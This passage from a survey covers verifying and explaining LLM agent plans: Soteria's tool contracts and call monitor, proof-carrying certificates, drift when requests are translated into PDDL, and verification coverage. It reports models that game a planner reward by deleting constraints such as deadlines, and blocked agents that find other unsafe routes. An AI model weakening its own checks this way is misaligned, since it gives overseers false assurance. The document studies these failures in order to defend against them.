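Some effects are also hard to express as a fixed list. For example, driving a truck moves every parcel inside it, however many there are. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) studies effects that depend on the circumstances or change objects the action doesn't name. Its agent learns these effects from a limited number of trials by comparing the states before and after each action.

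### Contracts and rules for tool-using agents

Many language-model agents act by calling software tools, such as one that looks up an airline booking and one that cancels it. Even without a simulator of the airline or a complete model of its database, people can write down what each tool requires and what the airline's policy forbids.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that checks an agent's plan against two kinds of requirement. A tool contract consists of a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its output. A payment tool might require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number. A policy rule covers the sequence of calls. For example, the airline's rule that an agent must check for flown flights before cancelling becomes

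∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true.

Every cancellation c must follow a check c′ that found no flight on the same reservation had been flown.

A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the policy document and the tool descriptions, and people then correct them. People also check the policy clause by clause to make sure that each rule about changing data has at least one formula, if the record of tool calls would show whether the agent had followed that rule. The work took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for a shop and 41 for general computer work. This review can show that no such clause was overlooked, but it can't show that each formula matches the meaning of its clause or that the policy contains every rule it should.

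### The cancellation plan that skipped a check

Soteria's plans can branch, because the right action often depends on what a tool returns. One proposed plan for cancelling reservation RES123 works like this:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel. Otherwise, refuse.

The plan looks sensible and applies the airline's 24-hour rule correctly, but it never checks whether the customer has already taken one of the flights.

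Soteria translates the plan, the contracts and the rules into Dafny, a program verifier that tries to prove statements about every possible run of a program. The translation adds a log for each tool that the rules mention. At the end of the branch that cancels, the cancellation log has one entry and the log of flown-flight checks is empty. The rule requires a matching earlier check, so the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan before calling any tool and tells the language model which rule the plan breaks.

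The other checks require every call to meet its tool's precondition, every stage of the plan to be reachable, and at least one branch to be open at each stage. A plan with branches only for bookings made less than 24 hours ago and more than 24 hours ago, for instance, would get stuck on a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.

Suppose the language model repairs the plan so that it runs the missing check and cancels only if the check finds no flown flights. The proof then supports the claim that this plan will not cancel a reservation unless a check has first found that none of its flights has been flown. A simulator could support this claim only for the cases it had run, whereas the proof covers every result that the contracts allow. The proof doesn't establish that RES123 has no flown flights. That claim can be made only after the check has run, with the tool's answer as its source.

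Policy rules can also restrict where a value comes from, for example by requiring that a refund amount come from a reservation lookup. The verifier tracks which tools contributed to each value, somewhat like a causal link for data. But it labels values by tool, not by individual call, so if a plan looks up two reservations, the proof can show that the refund amount came from a lookup but not which one.

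### Warnings, blocked calls and broken contracts

The language model gets a fixed number of attempts to repair a plan, eight in the main experiments. If some rules remain unproved, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and puts the unproved rules into the agent's prompt as warnings. This fallback seems to be uncommon when Soteria has a library of ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. In a test on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 rounds of planning ended with a fully verified plan with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

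A fully verified plan doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent can depart from it. Soteria therefore has a monitor that examines every call before it runs. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 without the flown-flight check, the monitor blocks the call and returns an instruction to run the check first. The agent can then use the plan to return to the task.

The monitor also compares each tool's output with its contract. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria aborts the task. The proof assumed that tools satisfy their contracts, so the system can no longer rely on the proof after such a failure. The system should withdraw any claim in its explanation that depended on the broken contract, including claims about future steps.

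These events call for different sentences:

| Event | What the explanation can say |
|---|---|
| The verifier proves a rule | "No branch of this plan breaks the flown-flight rule, provided that the tools keep their contracts." |
| Attempts run out before a proof | "The system has not shown that this plan follows the flown-flight rule. The monitor will check each cancellation." |
| The monitor blocks a call | "The system blocked the cancellation because the agent had not checked for flown flights." |
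| A tool breaks its contract | "The system stopped because the cancellation tool returned a reservation that was still active." |

Soteria gives its warnings to the agent, but they would be just as useful to the customer or a supervisor. A system that displayed only "plan checked" would hide which rules had been proved.

The abort is limited because the monitor receives only what the tool returns. If the flown-flight check wrongly reports that no flight has been flown, the monitor accepts the answer because it has the right form. The explanation should therefore read "the check found no flown flights", which names the source, rather than "no flights have been flown".

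A monitor is also better at preventing forbidden actions than at making required ones happen. In one set of tasks, an agent that writes a file must then read it back, and the monitor can't make it do so by blocking calls. The advance proof can show that every branch leading to success includes this read, and the monitor checks at the end whether it happened.

### What 100% conformance means

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Every task conformed to all the rules with every model. Without Soteria, or with one of three other safeguards, no model exceeded 93% conformance on any set of tasks.

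The monitor was responsible for most of this. The table gives results on the 50 airline tasks as the researchers added Soteria's parts one by one. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
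| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying the plan in advance had only a small effect on conformance because the agents could depart from the plan. An explanation that cites the advance proof therefore describes the plan, so a claim about what the agent did must be supported by the monitor's record.

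The monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so a working monitor should score at or near 100%. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The 100% figure shows that the agents followed the monitor's final rules, which may not be quite the same as following the airline's policy.

A clean record in a simulator only puts an upper bound on a model's violation rate. By the rule of three, 207 tasks without a violation would put that rate below about 1.4%. The monitor's guarantee comes from checking every call, so it doesn't depend on the number of tasks. Rules that depend on a call's own result are an exception, because the monitor can't finish checking them until the call has run.

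Success rates are a more informative test, since a system could conform perfectly by refusing to do anything. Soteria had the highest success rate for every model on every set of tasks, beating the best alternative by about 5 to 44 percentage points. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, discusses an earlier experiment with a contrasting result. A safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A verified plan gives a blocked agent a safe route to follow, which probably explains some of the difference, though the two experiments used different tasks, models and rules.

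Soteria's advantage has limits. On airline tasks repeated five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three repair attempts, Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of tasks and the AgentSpec safeguard on 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the general computer tasks without safeguards, counting runs with violations, and 18.6% with Soteria. Extra planning also raised the cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents.

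### A certificate for each deletion

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes attaching a proof to each action. The language model suggests an action, and a small program checks its precondition, carries it out and checks its postcondition. The certificate contains the states before and after the action, with proofs that both conditions held. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can verify the certificate later without running the language model again. Certificates form a chain in which each action must start from the state where the previous one ended.

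In Koomullil's main example, which is invented, a user asks an agent to delete drafts more than 30 days old and merge the remaining notes. The precondition for a deletion is that the file exists, is more than 30 days old, belongs to the user and lies within the permitted folders. The agent proposes deleting "old_meeting.md", which is 52 days old and meets every condition, so the deletion goes ahead. It also proposes deleting "team_design.md", but the program blocks this because the file belongs to the team. Seven of the nine proposed deletions go ahead, and the agent merges the remaining notes.

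The explanation "The system did not delete team_design.md because the file belongs to the team" is unusually secure. An ordinary program blocked the deletion by testing ownership, so the stated reason is the actual cause. For the deletion that went ahead, the certificate supports the statement "old_meeting.md was 52 days old, belonged to you and was in a permitted folder". This explains why the system allowed the deletion but, as with any check, not why the language model proposed it. The certificate also doesn't show that the file was a draft, because the precondition never tests for that.

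According to Koomullil, the proof shows that the program evaluated the conditions correctly, but not that they are the right conditions. The program also evaluates them against its own record of the files, so if that record gives the wrong owner, the proof will be valid but the explanation will be wrong.

Soteria examines a whole plan before the agent starts, including branches the agent may never take. Koomullil's program checks actions as they come up, so it can stop a bad deletion but can't warn that a later step will fail. Its certificates are more useful afterward, when an auditor wants evidence about a particular file.

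Koomullil also ran a real test of the checking program with 18 unsafe actions, such as reading a password file or deleting someone else's work. GPT-5, the agent in the test, almost always refused hidden instructions to take such actions, so Koomullil inserted the actions directly. The program blocked 12 of the 18 (67%), well short of the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance. A simple list of forbidden patterns blocked five.

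The six actions that got through didn't break any written condition. Five were deletions within a limit of five per task, and the other moved a recently changed file, which was allowed because the rule for moving files had no age condition. The proofs for these actions would therefore be valid, and it would be true to explain that the rules permitted them, but not that they were safe.

All 13 records of blocked actions contained the failed condition, the value that broke it, the value the rule required and the agent's original proposal, which is enough to fill in a template. One of these records was for a harmless request to inspect a file outside the permitted area. The program also allowed all six legitimate file changes in the test, including deletions. With only six trials, the exact 95% upper limit on the rate of wrongly blocked changes is 39%, so the program could still be blocking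 more than a third of legitimate changes.

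## Errors in the rules and goals that the checker is given

A verifier checks a plan against the rules, starting state and goal it is given. In many systems, a language model also writes these by translating an English request into PDDL. If the translation is wrong, the explanation can be misleading even when the verifier checks the plan correctly.

Suppose the dispatcher asks for the parcel to reach the clinic before closing time. The language model writes the goal as "parcel at clinic" and leaves out the deadline. The validator accepts the plan load, refuel, drive, unload, and the explanation reads, "Refuelling lets the truck drive to the clinic, and unloading puts the parcel there, which is the goal." The validation record supports every claim, including the one about the goal, because the problem file contains that same goal. But the truck may still arrive after the clinic closes.

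Semantic drift occurs when the formal version of a task can be solved but no longer matches what the user asked for. For example, the system may lose a deadline that it was supposed to include. This differs from deciding to leave a requirement out of the formal model.

The starting state and the rules can be wrong as well:

| Error in the PDDL | Effect on the check | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
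| The goal has no deadline | accepts a delivery at any hour | "The plan achieves the goal." |
| The starting state includes a fuelled truck | accepts load, drive, unload | "The truck already has fuel." |
| Driving doesn't require fuel | accepts load, drive, unload | "Nothing in the plan depends on refuelling." |
| Driving requires a parcel on board | rejects any trip with an empty truck | "The truck can't drive because it has no parcel." |

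The first three errors make the task easier, so the system finds a plan and nothing signals a problem. The last makes some tasks impossible, which somebody will probably notice when the system can't plan an ordinary trip.

### One approved plan in five

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often drift occurs in four PlanBench domains: Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. A language model translated each task into PDDL, and a conventional planner had 60 seconds to solve it. If the planner succeeded, another program compared the PDDL with a correct version. The PDDL counted as faithful if it preserved the goal, the objects and their types, and the rules for the actions.

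The table compares three methods. The first, LLM+P, prompts a language model (here GPT-4o) to write the PDDL. The second trains a model by rewarding it whenever the planner finds a plan. The third is the method Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Method | Solved | Solved and faithful | Share of solved tasks that had drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Training on planner success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
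| Zhang and colleagues' method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Models trained only on planner success solved more tasks than LLM+P but solved fewer faithfully. A model that writes its own test can earn the reward by making the test easier. For example, if the truck can't reach the clinic in time, the model can turn a failure into a success by deleting the deadline. The trained models started from Qwen2.5-7B, which is much smaller than GPT-4o, but the difference in size explains little of the extra drift, because LLM+P had a drift rate of only 22.1% with Qwen2.5-7B.

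Error messages from the planner didn't fix the problem either. When GPT-4o could revise its PDDL up to five times in response to them, it solved 54.3% of tasks, but 20.8% of those had drifted.

So about 20 of every 100 approved plans from LLM+P are for a different task from the one the user described. Zhang and colleagues sorted the drifted cases into four types, and the 20 would divide among them roughly as follows. The parcel examples are illustrations.

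| Type of drift | Cases per 100 approved plans | Parcel example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rules for actions | 7 | driving doesn't need fuel |
| Weakened goal | 6 | the dispatcher also wanted the truck back, but the goal mentions only the parcel |
| Wrong objects or types | 4 | the PDDL treats two parcels as one |
| Missing constraint | 3 | the deadline has disappeared |

All 100 plans passed validation, so their validation records don't show which 20 have drifted. If errors are independent, someone who relies on five such plans has a chance of 1 − 0.796⁵, or about 68%, of receiving at least one that has drifted. At a drift rate of 6.4%, the chance is still 28%. Some drifted plans would work anyway, since the truck might happen to arrive before closing time, but the explanation's claim that it will would be unsupported.

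To reduce drift, Zhang and colleagues trained one model to write the PDDL, predict whether the planner will find a plan, and repair the PDDL when it doesn't. The prediction task was essential, since the drift rate was 33.3% without it. This is surprising because the planner's verdict, which the model learned to predict, doesn't measure faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing most of the network between the three tasks leaves the model fewer ways to game the reward, but their proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions.

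When the planner had solved both a faithful translation and a drifted one, the model scored the faithful one higher about 89% of the time. A system could therefore warn the user when a translation scores low, as long as it labels the score as a model's prediction.

### Why studies of GPT-4o disagree

Other studies of GPT-4o report both far more and far less drift, largely because they define a correct translation differently.

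In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a correct domain file and asked it to write only the problem file. Of the files it wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct.

To count as correct, a file had to be equivalent to a reference file. With the same actions in both, this means that some one-to-one renaming f turns one task into the other:

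f(s₀) = s₀′ and f(S_G) = S_G′,

where s₀ and s₀′ are the starting states, and S_G and S_G′ are the sets of states that satisfy each goal. The files don't need to look alike. If there is no road back from the clinic, "parcel at clinic" and "parcel at clinic and truck at clinic" are equivalent goals, because the truck has to be there to unload and can't leave afterwards. The benchmark's program therefore adds all such implied facts to both goals before it compares them.

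The 24.8% figure probably exaggerates how often GPT-4o misunderstood the task. Many errors came from adding object types to domains that don't use them, perhaps because the model had seen versions that do. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, used a more lenient test. A formalizer is a language model that translates a task into formal notation and leaves the search for a plan to a conventional planner. Their formalizer had to write both the domain file and the problem file, but they checked only whether the resulting plan worked under the correct rules. On 100 Blocksworld tasks described in PDDL-like English, GPT-4o's files had a solution in 64 cases, and 60 of those plans worked. When GPT-4o wrote the plans directly, 33 worked.

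By this measure, only four of the 64 solvable translations led to a wrong plan. As with PSALM-V's learned rules, though, a working plan doesn't prove that the translated rules are right. The lenient test may be enough for someone who only wants the parcel delivered, but the stricter test is needed when the rules serve as reasons in an explanation.

Huang and Zhang also found that translation became harder as the English became more natural. People leave out what seems obvious. Someone who reads that a block is on top of a stack understands that nothing is on the block, so the robot can pick it up. The models often failed to write down that fact, which made the task unsolvable or the plan wrong. A dispatcher's request is likely to be written in this more natural English.

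### Current models

The best current models do much better on simple tasks than the older GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on writing problem files, with the correct domain file supplied. Their system accepted a file if its syntax was valid, the planner found a valid plan and a language-model critic judged that the file matched the request. They then compared the files with references. The ranges below cover prompts with and without a worked example.

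| Tasks and comparison | GPT-5.5 accepted | GPT-5.5 matched | Opus 4.7 accepted | Opus 4.7 matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, same meaning | 98–100% | 93–98% | 100% | 100% |
| Tasks with time or quantities, same structure | 97–98% | 7–13% | 93–100% | 22–25% |

On Planetarium's tasks, the gap between solvable and correct output has almost closed for some larger models. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini still matched the intended meaning in only 27–42% of cases, so accuracy depends heavily on the model.

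The second row is harder to interpret because no program was available to compare meanings for these tasks. Rosa and colleagues compared the files' structure instead, but files with different structures can express the same task, so the true rate of drift is unknown. They did find files with missing or incorrect quantities to optimise and incomplete starting values. The impressive results in the first row may not apply to a delivery before closing time, because that task involves time.

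The language-model critic did not reliably judge whether a file was faithful. In the main experiments, which used GPT-4.1-mini, Rosa and colleagues judged 24 outputs by hand and agreed with the critic on only 13. The critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. A stronger model would probably do better, but its approval would still not prove that a file was faithful.

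Translating the rules as well as the problem remains difficult. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) gave models a short description of each domain that didn't list the preconditions or effects. They then ran the planner's solutions in an environment with the correct rules. Nine of the 104 plans found with DeepSeek v4 Flash failed, as did 31 of 96 with Gemma 4 31B and 49 of 60 with Qwen 3.6 35B. A few of these failures may come from the language model that converted each plan into the environment's notation, since it made mistakes on about 2% of correct plans.

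*LAPI(S)2*, by Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, reports a similar gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 across seven standard domains. All of the model's plans passed validation against the rules it had written, but only 73% worked under the true rules, and in the Storage domain only 35% did. These results come from the best version of the system, which had already used feedback from a simulator with the true rules.

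The problem also occurs outside planning. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), GPT-5 translated logic problems into formal statements, and 98–99% of these statements compiled in the set-ups that didn't split the work into two stages. As the paper points out, neither this figure nor the accuracy of the answers shows whether the statements were faithful to the original problems.

The most useful safeguard in Laule and colleagues' system compares the plan with the original request. In a separate call, the language model is given the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL, so that its feedback concerns the task and not the way the PDDL expresses it. In a domain about moving rings between pegs, for example, the feedback can identify that the plan moves a ring with another ring on top of it. When the researchers removed this safeguard, failed plans rose from 9 to 28 out of 106 tasks.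 It worked less well with Gemma, which often missed faults in the plans.

### Wrong starting facts

Huang and Zhang examined a sample of GPT-4o's failures and found mistakes most often in the problem file, commonly in the starting state, which is just a list of facts, or in the goal.

A mistake in the planner's input is easier to notice when it blocks valid plans than when it allows invalid ones. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery task in which the model left out a road. Without it, the truck couldn't move, so the planner found no solution. The planner's diagnostics helped locate the gap, and the model added the road. If the model had instead wrongly stated that the truck had a full tank, the planner would have found a shorter plan and reported no problem.

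A repair loop can also introduce this kind of mistake, because the model can easily make a task solvable by adding a convenient fact. Musumeci and colleagues therefore instruct the model not to change the starting state during repairs. This prevents the model from making the task easier by inventing facts about the starting state, but any mistake in its first version of that state remains.

Even a perfect translation can go out of date. If someone drives the truck after the system records a full tank, the validator will still check the plan as if the tank were full. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues often observed agents acting without looking at the current state, and such agents are especially likely to rely on outdated facts. An explanation can give the source and time of a fact: "According to the depot's log at 8 a.m., the tank was full." The dispatcher can then decide whether to check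 it.

### Testing the rules on possible and impossible tasks

Tasks with known answers can expose mistakes in the rules. Vasileiou and colleagues built their repair system, EgRAT, around this idea:

1. A language model receives an English description of the domain and the names of its actions and facts, and writes the preconditions and effects.
2. A logic solver tests these rules on ten tasks that have a solution and ten that don't.
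3. If the rules block a task that has a solution, they are too strict. A program finds a minimal unsatisfiable subset, here a set of rules that together make the task impossible.
4. If the rules allow a plan for an impossible task, they are too permissive. The program extracts that plan and the rules that make it work.
5. The language model receives the explanation of one failure and revises the rules. The process repeats up to ten times.

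In one example of rules that are too strict, the robot can put a block on another only if the first block is on the table. But picking up a block takes it off the table, so the robot can never stack anything. EgRAT returns exactly these two rules to the model, with a message that at least one is wrong.

The parcel example can illustrate rules that are too permissive. Suppose there is a road back from the clinic, and the model's rules omit the fact that driving needs fuel. A suitable test would start with the truck at the clinic with an empty tank and set the goal of returning to the depot. This should be impossible, because the truck can refuel only at the depot. The faulty rules allow the plan "drive to the depot", which reveals a mistake that ten ordinary deliveries might never expose.

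The tests need to include both solvable and unsolvable problems, because rules that allow everything pass every test that has a solution, and rules that forbid everything pass every test that has none.

Vasileiou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 in six domains and deliberately damaged the English descriptions by removing, adding or reversing 40%, 60% or 80% of the preconditions and effects. In 15 of the resulting 18 settings, EgRAT arrived at rules that passed all 20 tests, after 6.4 rounds on average. A version that told the model which task had failed, but not which rules were responsible, succeeded in only three settings. In 12 settings, its best rules solved none of the ten solvable tasks, apparently because the model had responded to failures by forbidding more and more.

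Detailed feedback helped much more here than in the earlier experiments, where GPT-4 was repairing plans. The explanation may matter more in this case because a failed test could be due to any precondition or effect in the domain, whereas a failed plan gives the model a fairly short list of steps to reconsider.

### Why Mystery stayed unsolved

All three failures were in Mystery Blocksworld, which uses names such as "harmony" and "feast":

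| Damage to the description | Solvable tasks passed | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 60% | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 80% | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

At the two lower levels, the rules were too permissive. They allowed every plan that should exist, but they also allowed plans for four and seven of the impossible tasks, respectively. At the highest level, the rules were mostly too strict.

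The permissive rules are more dangerous for explanations. A planner using them could return an impossible plan, and a validator using the same rules would accept it. The explanation would cite preconditions that the plan does meet, but it could not cite the one that would show the error, because that precondition is missing from the rules.

For the same reason, EgRAT's feedback is probably less helpful when a rule is missing. In the parcel example, the program would report that driving requires a road and that driving moves the truck. Both rules are correct, so the model has to infer what else driving should require. With ordinary names, it can use background knowledge about trucks. Vasileiou and colleagues suspect that Mystery's names prevented this. If so, the results in the other domains depend partly on the model's background knowledge, and a company with unusual rules may get results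 closer to those in Mystery. The scores were still improving when the experiment stopped, so more rounds might also help.

Passing 20 tests doesn't prove that the rules are correct. Somebody who knows the domain has to write the tests, and EgRAT assumes that the tests' starting states and goals are right. It could catch a missing fuel rule only if a test included a truck without fuel, and a mistake about closing times only if a test included a truck that can't arrive before the clinic closes.

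### Would showing the rules help?

People can review some parts of the PDDL more easily than others. The rules usually stay the same from one delivery to the next, so an expert can reasonably inspect them carefully just once. For example, He and colleagues reviewed an airline's policy in only a few hours. The goal and the starting state change with each request, and often only the person who made the request knows what it meant.

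Showing the rules in an explanation can help users catch mistakes in them, but an ordinary explanation shows only the rules the plan uses. A dispatcher can object to a wrong rule, such as "driving requires a parcel on board", if the explanation includes it. If the rule that driving requires fuel is missing, the dispatcher sees a correct statement that driving requires a road and has to notice the omission.

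The lost deadline is easier to make visible. The system can display the original request next to the goal that the validator used:

- Request: "Get the parcel to the clinic before closing time."
- Goal used in the check: the parcel is at the clinic.

An ordinary program should write the second line from a template. A language model that has seen the request might write "the parcel is at the clinic before closing time", which would hide the mistake the comparison is meant to reveal.

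Another approach is to show the dispatcher what the rules would allow, such as a delivery at midnight or a truck driving back with an empty tank, and ask whether each should be allowed. This turns EgRAT's impossible tasks into questions that a person can answer without reading any rules. Choosing the questions is difficult because, once the deadline has been lost, nothing in the system indicates that midnight matters. The system would need to try many variations or use a language model to suggest some from the original request.

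It is still unknown how many of the 20 drifted plans a dispatcher would catch. The success of Laule and colleagues' safeguard gives some reason for optimism, because it also checks a plan without using the PDDL. But that safeguard relies on a language model, and people may be less patient with an 80-step plan. Rosa and colleagues propose explaining the PDDL back to the user and revising it through dialogue, but leave this to future work.

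## Conditions no critic checks and the strongest claim that remains true

Even if the system translates the dispatcher's request perfectly, deadline included, the delivery can still fail. The truck might have a flat tyre, or a tree might fall across the road an hour after the validator accepts the plan. This isn't semantic drift, because nobody tried to model tyres or trees. Verification coverage is the share of what matters about a plan that some verifier checks. It is almost always below 100%, so an explanation that reports only successful checks can be accurate and still leave the reader too confident.

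### The qualification problem

John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A rule for using the boat can include so many conditions that it is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. Nobody can list all the conditions for an action's success, which is known as the qualification problem. McCarthy imagines a person who rejects the solution to a river-crossing puzzle because the boat might leak and, once that is ruled out, because a sea monster might swallow it.

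McCarthy proposes a rule with an open exception: a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. A program then assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. In the notation that Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, uses for robots, the rule for the truck would be

driving is possible ⇔ truck at depot ∧ road from depot to clinic ∧ truck fuelled ∧ ¬abnormal(driving).

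The program treats "abnormal" as false by default. If someone reports a flat tyre and a rule lists flat tyres as abnormal, the program withdraws its conclusion.

The PDDL version of driving has no such exception, so three preconditions are enough for the truck to drive. According to McCarthy, this convention suits a river-crossing puzzle, where nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions, but at a real river the same conclusion is only a hypothesis. Similarly, when the three preconditions hold, "the truck can drive" is true in the domain model but remains a conjecture about the real truck.

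Less obviously, an action can also happen without having its usual effect. Thielscher distinguishes such failures, as when a robot's gripper drops a block, from obstacles that make an action impossible. If a driver unloaded the parcel at the wrong desk, the validator would still record "parcel at clinic", because in the domain model an action always has its effects.

Side effects are the reverse problem. A validator treats an action's listed effects as its only effects, so its record can't show that a plan does no harm. For example, refuelling might use up the month's fuel allowance without this appearing in the record.

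More checking doesn't remove the problem, because the world can change after a check. Thielscher discusses a standard example, a car that won't start because a potato is blocking its tail pipe. The driver could inspect the pipe, but someone could still block it while the driver walks round to the front door.

### What "no objection" means

Kambhampati and colleagues note that real critics can often give only "no objection" certificates. On a Mars rover mission, for example, a power specialist might confirm that the battery will last but have no opinion on whether the rover's arm can reach the rock. If five specialists have no objection, the plan has passed five separate reviews, but it can still contain a fault that none of them checked for.

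A PDDL validator gives a stronger verdict because it checks everything that validity requires under the domain model. Even then, the guarantee is only relative to that model. Kambhampati and colleagues call a plan accepted by VAL "guaranteed correct by its model".

Published claims are not always this careful. In the abstract of their study of four scheduling tasks, Gundawar and colleagues promise that every output is "guaranteed correct", but they later write that the critics deem every solution correct. Only the second claim is accurate. In one task, the goal was to meet as many friends as possible in a day, but as the paper describes it, the only critic apart from the format check tested whether each meeting was feasible. A pass therefore supports the claim that all the planned meetings are possible, but not that the plan includes as many friends as possible.

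### What the travel critics covered

Travel planning shows how much critics can leave unchecked. The benchmark *TravelPlanner* (2024) has 13 constraints, which *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) counts as eight commonsense rules and five hard ones. Gundawar and colleagues turned such constraints into critics and added a critic for the plan's format. The table lists some requirements a traveller might have.

| Requirement | Critic? | What a pass supports |
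|---|---|---|
| Stay within budget | yes | "The listed costs are within your budget." |
| Right type of room | yes | "The listing gives the room type you wanted." |
| No repeated restaurants | yes | "No restaurant appears twice." |
| Real places | yes | "Every place is in the database." |
| Attractions open on arrival | no | nothing |
| No needless detours | no | nothing |
| Enough time at each attraction | no | nothing |
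| Suits unstated tastes | no | nothing |

Even the rows with critics need careful wording. When Gundawar and colleagues had a language model write a budget critic, they told it which data were available. The restaurant table included average costs, but the attraction table had no prices, so a critic based on these tables can't count admission fees. Neither table had opening hours.

"Real places" is also weaker than it sounds. In an example from the scheduling study, GPT-4o mini planned a trip to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, and booked the traveller into "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". The critics flagged the room's minimum stay but not its location, presumably because the benchmark's database lists the room in Myrtle Beach.

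The names of checks can mislead in other benchmarks too. *VeriTrip* (2026) has a check called "is_within_budget" that allows the cost to exceed the budget by up to 10%, so a $1,540 trip would pass with a $1,400 budget. Its check on accommodation preferences requires only one of the planned rooms to match. An explanation should therefore be worded to match what the check computes.

*TREK* (2026) points out that in TravelPlanner, GPT-4 Turbo converts the free-form plan into structured data before the checks run. If it misreads a hotel's name, the program checks the wrong hotel.

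Passing such checks is fairly weak evidence that a trip is good. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang et al., 2025) compared generated itineraries with real ones from travel agencies for 703 requests. The best system, built on GPT-4o mini, passed both feasibility checks on 97.3% of requests and all the checks on sensible planning on 63.7%, but it beat the real itinerary in only 16.2% of cases. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the system, because a language model had written each request from the real itinerary, which was therefore bound to fit. That advantage alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

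### Measuring coverage

A simple measure of coverage is

coverage = requirements that some verifier checks / requirements that matter.

Coverage, the share of requirements that critics check, is easy to confuse with the pass rate. *Trip+* (2026), for example, scores hard constraints by dividing the number of checks passed by the number evaluated. If a traveller has five requirements and the plan passes the only three that are checked, the pass rate is 100% but coverage is 60%. Removing a critic that plans often fail can raise the pass rate while lowering coverage.

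Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, provide the numbers for a worked example. They listed by hand the requirements in three descriptions of robots working with people, and then identified those that their verification tool could test:

| Scenario | Requirements | Verifiable | Share |
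|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee delivery | 19 | 12 | 63% |
| Transport guided by a user | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Factory | 26 | 18 | 69% |
| Total | 71 | 52 | 73% |

Most of the other 19 requirements involved things the formal model doesn't represent or the tool can't test. For instance, the model can't detect physical damage, so checking the model can't show that the robot avoids causing any. These shares are upper limits on coverage, because somebody still has to write each check correctly.

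A language model can help with the sorting, but not perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 88.7% of the requirements correctly and recognised 94.2% of the verifiable ones. It made eight mistakes, excluding three verifiable requirements and including five that the tool couldn't verify. Wrongly including a requirement is worse for an explanation, because the system may count it as covered when no meaningful check exists.

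The denominator is harder to settle because, given the qualification problem, no list of what matters is ever complete. Any percentage is therefore relative to a particular list, which might come from the user's request, from past failures or from a written policy, as in the clause-by-clause review of the airline rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the definition of coverage for AI agents as an open question. It notes that the usual software measure, the share of code that the tests run, doesn't carry over to agents, and suggests that a list of ways to fail may be more informative.

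A percentage also counts every requirement equally. The requirements could be weighted by importance, but naming the unchecked ones usually makes a better explanation. For example, "We didn't check the opening hours" is more useful to a traveller than "80% coverage".

### Language models as judges

Language models can detect problems that nobody wrote a rule for. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a robot that tries to pour water into an upside-down glass. The system uses a language model to examine each action alongside its neighbours and find missing, redundant and misplaced steps.

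The system also translates the task into a logical formula, but this guarantees little. For "heat water, add tea, serve", the formula is

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve),

where F means "at some point". Serving the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. Catching that mistake depends on the language model's judgement.

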